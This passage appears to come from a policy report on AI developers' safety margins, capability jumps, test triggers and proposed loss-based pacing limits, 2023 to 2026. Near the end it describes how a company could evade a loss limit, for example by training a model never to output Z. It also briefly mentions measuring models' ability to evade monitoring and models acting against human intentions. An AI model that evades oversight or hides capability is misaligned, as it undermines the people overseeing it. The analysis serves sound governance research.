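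This agrees with the evidence from cyber tests, where Mythos Preview looked like a one-time rise from an unusually large training run. But the line is fitted to a small number of points, some of which are unnamed internal models, and adding a step gives it another way to fit them. 1.63 also lies inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data do not favour one reading over the other. dprkay's guess combines the two, with progress at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and about twice the old pace by the autumn.

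The choice matters little for a margin today, as the example from the start of the report shows. There, eight months of ordinary progress used 8 points of a 20-point margin, and allowances for a possible jump and understated ability used another 10. At 1.63 times the old pace, ordinary progress uses 13 points, and the total exceeds the margin by 3. At 1.9 times, the total exceeds it by about 5. Even at 1.3 times, the low end of what METR thought plausible, the total is slightly more than the margin.

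The causes of the speedup matter more for a safety margin that has to last through 2027. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training computation that the share may not be able to double again, so a speedup from that source should level off. Gains from working through a backlog end when the backlog runs out, and hiring gets harder as a company grows. Help from AI is the only proposed cause that tends to increase as models improve, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence for it.

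## Safety margins in developers' rules and how they have fared, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published rules in 2023 and 2024 that tied safety tests to growth in effective compute. Only Anthropic specified its safety margin as a number. All three companies have since rewritten their rules, and models have come close to several of the rules' capability thresholds.

### The numbers in the first rules

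Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, published in September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). As a buffer, the company aimed for a model that only just triggered the tests to need about six times as much effective compute before it became dangerous.

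| Rules | Rise in effective compute that triggers tests | Tests by the calendar | Stated margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | Every three months | Sixfold |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold | As often as needed | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", with no number |

Anthropic made its buffer larger than its test interval so that training could continue while the tests ran. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and its effective compute grows fourfold by the next, which leaves a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 from the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had promised to pause until safeguards were ready, so the buffer did not have to allow for building them. But the remaining factor of 1.5 had to cover growth during the tests, any jump, and any ability the tests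 had missed.

If Google DeepMind had tested only after each sixfold increase in effective compute, it would have used up a buffer the size of Anthropic's, though its three-month rule would normally have required a test sooner.

### What replaced the multiples

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but applied it to performance on automated tests in risky subjects, and lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement that staff informally forecast whether a model might improve enough to matter before the next full round of tests.

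Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold figure in February 2025. It now sets an alert threshold, meant to trigger if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests, and says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. In principle this is better than a fixed multiple, because the margin can grow with the trend rate r. But outsiders can't check whether the margin is wide enough without knowing how the company sets it.

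OpenAI removed its twofold trigger in April 2025. Its revised rules called for tests on every frontier model it planned to release and on internal agents that substantially advanced the frontier.

Anthropic made a larger change with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and provides for outside review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has the same structure. The first two Risk Reports came out about six months apart, in February and August 2026, although the company also publishes test results when it releases a model.

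A reader of the 2023 policy could calculate how long the margin would last. The later rules rely more on the company's judgement about each model, which is harder for outsiders to check. That judgement may be more accurate than a fixed margin, since nobody had shown that a sixfold rise in effective compute separated warning signs from dangerous capabilities.

### Two biological warnings in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, which included tighter security for the model's weights and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added these safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out, as they had for every earlier model, that the model had crossed the threshold for such help. It had not determined whether the model had done so. In one trial, people planning how to acquire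 a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as well as people who had only the internet.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied the safeguards meant for models with that capability.

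Both companies warned of this in February 2025. Anthropic wrote that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic's warning came about three months before its release, and OpenAI's about five months before. Both warnings probably came before the models crossed the thresholds, but nobody can be certain because the tests could not measure exactly how close the models were.

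The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical test of this kind, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. A small trial can only place the model's effect within a wide range. A company that acts as soon as the top of that range reaches the red line has some protection against E, the amount by which tests understate ability. Both companies also had safeguards ready at launch, so there was no dangerous period while engineers built them.

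In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold for cyberattack capability, and the early warning worked as intended. Google judged that a later version might reach the dangerous level within months, and it sped up work on safeguards.

Safeguards can also fail after a company has switched them on. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The company revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. The margin condition does not cover such a gap because it assumes that danger ends once safeguards are in place.

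### Mythos and the missing cyber line

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's skill at attacking software, although the company's safety policy did not require this. The policy's 2025 versions had listed cyberattacks as a subject to investigate, without a formal threshold like the one for biological weapons.

There was therefore no threshold that the warning could have come before. Anthropic warned the public only after the model had the ability, when staff had already been using an early version for six weeks. But the warning came before the public could use the model, and selected companies had a chance to repair flaws before then.

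Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on the day staff began using the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed on 2 April, five days before the announcement. A company may therefore have little time to write a rule for an ability once it appears, though the dates do not show that Mythos Preview influenced either version.

The Mythos decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model when its rules don't require it to. It is weaker evidence that the rules work, because a company under more commercial pressure could have released the same model without breaking them.

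### A line for the speed of research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is based on how fast capability is rising, unlike the biological threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set it at two years of ordinary progress in one year. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so crossing the threshold would have meant growth of roughly 35 × 35, or about 1,000-fold, in one year.

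The July 2026 version uses a different baseline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives its two conditions. Overall capability must be progressing, or be about to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing that research rather than from faster growth in computation or other inputs.

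In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR had found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by the time of the filing.

Whether Cotra is right depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had a faster stretch during or before that period, doubling the average would not meet the policy's threshold. Brinsa notes METR's caution that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later speedup look too large. METR's findings also apply mainly to well-specified tasks, whereas the policy covers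 overall capability.

The second condition is easier to meet, because the policy requires only that AI be a *plausible* cause. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning produced the speedup, Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast without AI being the cause. But METR's view would still be plausible unless there were much better evidence against it. Cotra's reading is reasonable for a precautionary rule, though the public evidence does not establish that Anthropic crossed the threshold.

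Cotra also explains why a doubling would be a large change. In a simple model, research output is the square root of labour multiplied by computation for experiments:

research output = √(labour × computation)

If computation stays the same, doubling the output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so Cotra estimates they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. That implies AI was initially worth four to nine times the human labour. Since good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses the figure is now about ten, with large uncertainty. Anthropic staff gave an average of 12 in informal polls about their own work, but METR treated those answers as very loose evidence.

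If this help keeps growing as models improve, r will keep rising too, and a company that updates its margin for a doubled pace may soon find the new margin too small.

### When the warning came

METR (2026) had questioned Anthropic's assessment of this risk in May, well before November. It reviewed the company's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. METR considered the staff survey small and its questions too coarse. It also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

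In its August report, Anthropic estimated the speedup at less than twofold and still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

Outside forecasts had been lower still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to multiply the speed of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In late September, six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated that the multiplier was at least 1.5.

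METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the public learned about it 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If the wording in Anthropic's filing was right, the public warning came shortly before the threshold was crossed.

The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it did not mean the company had reached the point of expected harm. But the company had used up part of its safety margin before anyone outside the company knew.

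### How long would a sixfold buffer last?

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a buffer of B lasts

months = 12 × ln(B) ÷ ln(g)

Growth of 12-fold a year would follow if training computation rose fourfold and better algorithms tripled its effect. With a sixfold gain from algorithms, growth would be 24-fold. These are assumptions for the calculation and not measurements of any company's growth. They give

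12 × ln(6) ÷ ln(12) = 8.7 months

12 × ln(6) ÷ ln(24) = 6.8 months

Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth gives about six months.

The table compares the two buffers with jumps measured earlier in the report. It counts each month ahead of trend, on any measure, as one month of ordinary growth in effective compute. It also assumes that the model starts exactly at the trigger, that the tests catch all its ability, and that the company can respond at once. A negative number means the jump alone exceeds the buffer.

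| Jump | Measure | Months ahead | Left of 8.7 months | Left of 6.8 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | ECI | About 0 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | Time horizon | About 22 | −13.3 | −15.2 |
| First reasoning models | ECI, step between trend lines | About 9 | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| Full version of o1 | ECI | About 16 | −7.3 | −9.2 |
| Announced o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 42 or more | −33.3 or worse | −35.2 or worse |
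| Mythos Preview | ECI, outside estimates | About 1 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's internal index | About 4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Mythos Preview | Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 (3 to 13) | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 3 (1 to 5) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | ECI | About 5 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Most of the jumps from 2026 fit inside the buffer if a test follows immediately. A three-month wait between tests reduces each figure in the last two columns by three months. Mythos Preview's cyber jump then exceeds both buffers, and Fable 5.2's lead exceeds the smaller one. If the test comes only after a fourfold rise in effective compute, the 8.7-month buffer has two months left and the 6.8-month buffer about one and a half. Only the table's two jumps of a month or less would then fit.

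The comparison is rough, and the largest estimates have the weakest data. GPT-4's 22 months come from a trend through two earlier models, and o3's estimate depends on a guess about GPT-3. Neither number is a sound basis for deciding how large a margin to set. The nine-month reasoning step has a much better baseline, and it would have used up the whole buffer even if testing took no time.

Faster progress also shortens the buffer. Before reasoning models, models gained about 4.6 ECI points in 8.7 months. At the later pace of 14 points a year, they gain that much in under four months. If the dangerous level is still the same distance above the trigger, the company has less than half as long to act.

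The same applies to Anthropic's research speedup. Doubling the pace squares the yearly growth factor, so 12-fold growth becomes 144-fold and 24-fold becomes 576-fold. A sixfold buffer would last 4.3 months at 144-fold growth and 3.4 months at 576-fold. The possible 16-week delay between the July models and METR's report is about 3.7 months, which is most of the first buffer and longer than the second.

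### Gains that a compute buffer misses

Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute was meant to include better training methods, but the company proposed tracking it through measures such as pretraining loss, which barely registers reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's December post, gives several examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
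| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost equal losses too, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by about 0.002, or roughly five weeks of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. Even if effective compute had been growing 24-fold a year, it would have risen only about 1.3-fold in five weeks. A rule that required tests after a fourfold rise would not have required them for o3, despite a gain of 22 points. The same calculation gives a rise of more than 50-fold for GPT-4.5, so the rule would have required tests for GPT-4.5 even though it was weaker than o3.

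The three-month calendar rule was therefore the more important protection against reasoning models, because it would have required tests no matter how little measured compute changed. When Anthropic extended the interval to six months in 2024, it also based the fourfold trigger on test performance, which partly made up for the longer wait.

A buffer measured in training computation also fails to account for gains made after training, since a user can give a finished model more time for each answer or better scaffolding. The announced version of o3, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI when it used more computation per puzzle, with no change in its training computation. Such gains have to be counted in E if testers could have found them at the time, or in r if they come from later improvements in methods.

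*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why regulators liked training scale as a measure. Large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so governments can see which companies are expanding, and scaling laws roughly predict what each run will produce. Those advantages shrink when progress comes from sources other than training scale, as it did with reasoning models.

OpenAI's faster pretraining in 2026 made loss useful again as a warning of some kinds of progress, but a developer could still switch back to reinforcement learning.

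### The case that the margins worked

Defenders of the current approach can point out that the best-measured general jumps equaled months of progress. Nothing in the pooled record resembles the 7,000-year jump in explosives. A company with a one-year margin, tests on every new model and safeguards ready in advance could have handled most of these jumps.

The 2025 cases are good evidence for precaution. Both companies warned of biological risk one model generation early. Each acted once its tests could not rule out that its model could help a novice, without waiting for proof that it could. They therefore did not have to prove that a model lacked this ability, which is the hardest problem in measuring ability.

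The Mythos Preview case also supports Barnett and Thiergart's argument that testing before release can catch a sudden jump in ability when the main risk is misuse by people.

Defenders may add that a model far ahead of trend has not necessarily crossed the whole margin. In the table, every model is exactly at the trigger before the jump. Many models are actually well below it, and a nine-month jump does no harm if the danger is still two years away.

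This is a strong argument about the models released so far. It depends on somebody knowing roughly which dangers to look for, which was easier for biological weapons than for software attacks. Companies had studied biological misuse for years and had trials and safeguards for it, whereas Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was a by-product of general improvement.

### The case that they are too small

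Critics can point to the same model, which was much further ahead of trend on cyber tests than on the ECI. An average over many abilities can move smoothly even when one of them jumps, and a jump in one may be enough to cause harm.

A margin for each ability would help, but the company has to know which abilities to measure. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The same complaint applies to effective compute. If nobody knows whether a dangerous ability will appear at twice or twenty times the current level, nobody can tell whether a sixfold buffer is large enough.

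Late recognition makes this worse. The public learned of the 2024 change in the ECI trend after about 20 months and of Anthropic's speedup after about 13. Either delay is longer than the sixfold buffer would last at 12-fold growth. Developers see their own results sooner, but outsiders depend on what developers publish.

Companies can also change a rule shortly before it would apply to them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against certain insiders stealing a model. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since defending against a determined employee is much harder than defending against most outsiders. Anthropic later revised the policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change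 thresholds when crossing one looks harmless.

Frequent revision can improve a developer's rules. Anthropic's July threshold for research speed may be easier to cross than the old one. If progress before AI assistance was 12-fold a year, doubling its pace would give 144-fold growth a year, far below the roughly 1,000-fold in version 2.2, so the warning would come earlier. A company that never revised its rules would also still be relying on a measure that missed reasoning models.

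The critics' case is stronger for new abilities than for those companies already test. The record gives more reason to trust early warnings for biological weapons than to trust safety margins in general, but even for biological weapons, the gap in Anthropic's classifier went unnoticed for almost a year.

### Wider margins and more frequent tests

The same formula gives the buffer needed for a jump like the nine-month reasoning step. The table leaves out E, so the buffer actually needed is larger.

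| Time to cover | Buffer at 12-fold growth | Buffer at 24-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine-month jump, monthly tests, safeguards ready | 8-fold | 14-fold |
| Nine-month jump, three-month tests, safeguards ready | 12-fold | 24-fold |
| Nine-month jump, three-month tests, five-month response | 34-fold | 90-fold |

As in the report's opening example, preparing safeguards in advance helps much more than testing more often.

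If a wider margin makes a rule take effect a year early, the company must pay for security and restrict users while the model may still be harmless. Its filters may block a biology student's ordinary question, for example. The company may also lose sales to a competitor with a narrower margin. That risk gives the company a reason to raise the threshold or interpret its test results more generously.

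More frequent tests help only if the tests can still measure improvement. Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest cyber tasks, and Anthropic's models had reached the top of the company's best task-based research tests. Running either set every week would not show how much the next model had improved. Developers need harder tests ready before the current ones stop measuring improvement, and harder tests can take a long time to build.

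### OpenAI's proposed common limits

Pachocki has proposed limits that would apply across companies. Developers would agree on a limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim quotes the proposal's example of a suitable milestone, which is a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning. After reaching the milestone, developers could agree on the next limit.

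Loss is useful for setting limits because it can still be measured after models have solved a benchmark, and because it reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on raw computation would miss. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra called it a natural metric for this purpose.

Any such limit would need a wider margin than it might seem. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would cross Pachocki's window for new transformative abilities, from about 0.70 to 0.68, in only seven weeks. If a limit at 0.70 had to protect against danger at 0.68, testing every three months would be too slow, because the value would fall by about 0.04 between tests. Over the eight months in the report's opening example, it would fall by about 0.10.

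*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives three objections from Kaplan. First, loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Second, a company can make its loss look worse without weakening the model, so the limit would be very easy to evade. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

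*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of how a company could evade such a limit. The company could train a model never to use the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing that letter is infinite, but it may still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. The paper therefore proposes that auditors inspect training data and algorithms, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out hidden ability.

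A shared limit also needs a common scale, since the companies' tokenizers differ. Measuring total loss per character would correct for that difference, but companies would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could create such a test fairly easily.

Kaplan accepts loss as one measure among several. The company also wants to track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan considers these measures compatible with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal for a waiting period after a new model finishes training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. Together, these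 measures cover more of the problem than loss alone, but they are harder to turn into a single limit, and most of the data would still come from the companies.

Larsen and colleagues would support a limit on loss despite its gaps. They think current base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so the limit could not work alone for long. But they expect it to gain some time and set a standard that others could improve.

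Larsen and colleagues are more concerned that the limit, though meant to protect the safety margin, could produce a jump when it ends, because companies could keep inventing better training methods without using them in large runs. If algorithms improved threefold a year during a six-month hold, the next run could gain a factor of about 1.7 from the backlog alone. At sixfold a year, it could gain about 2.4. Something similar may have happened by accident at OpenAI in 2026, when two years of unused research seem to have reached its models together. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit algorithmic progress as well, and they note that developers might lift the restrictions only gradually.
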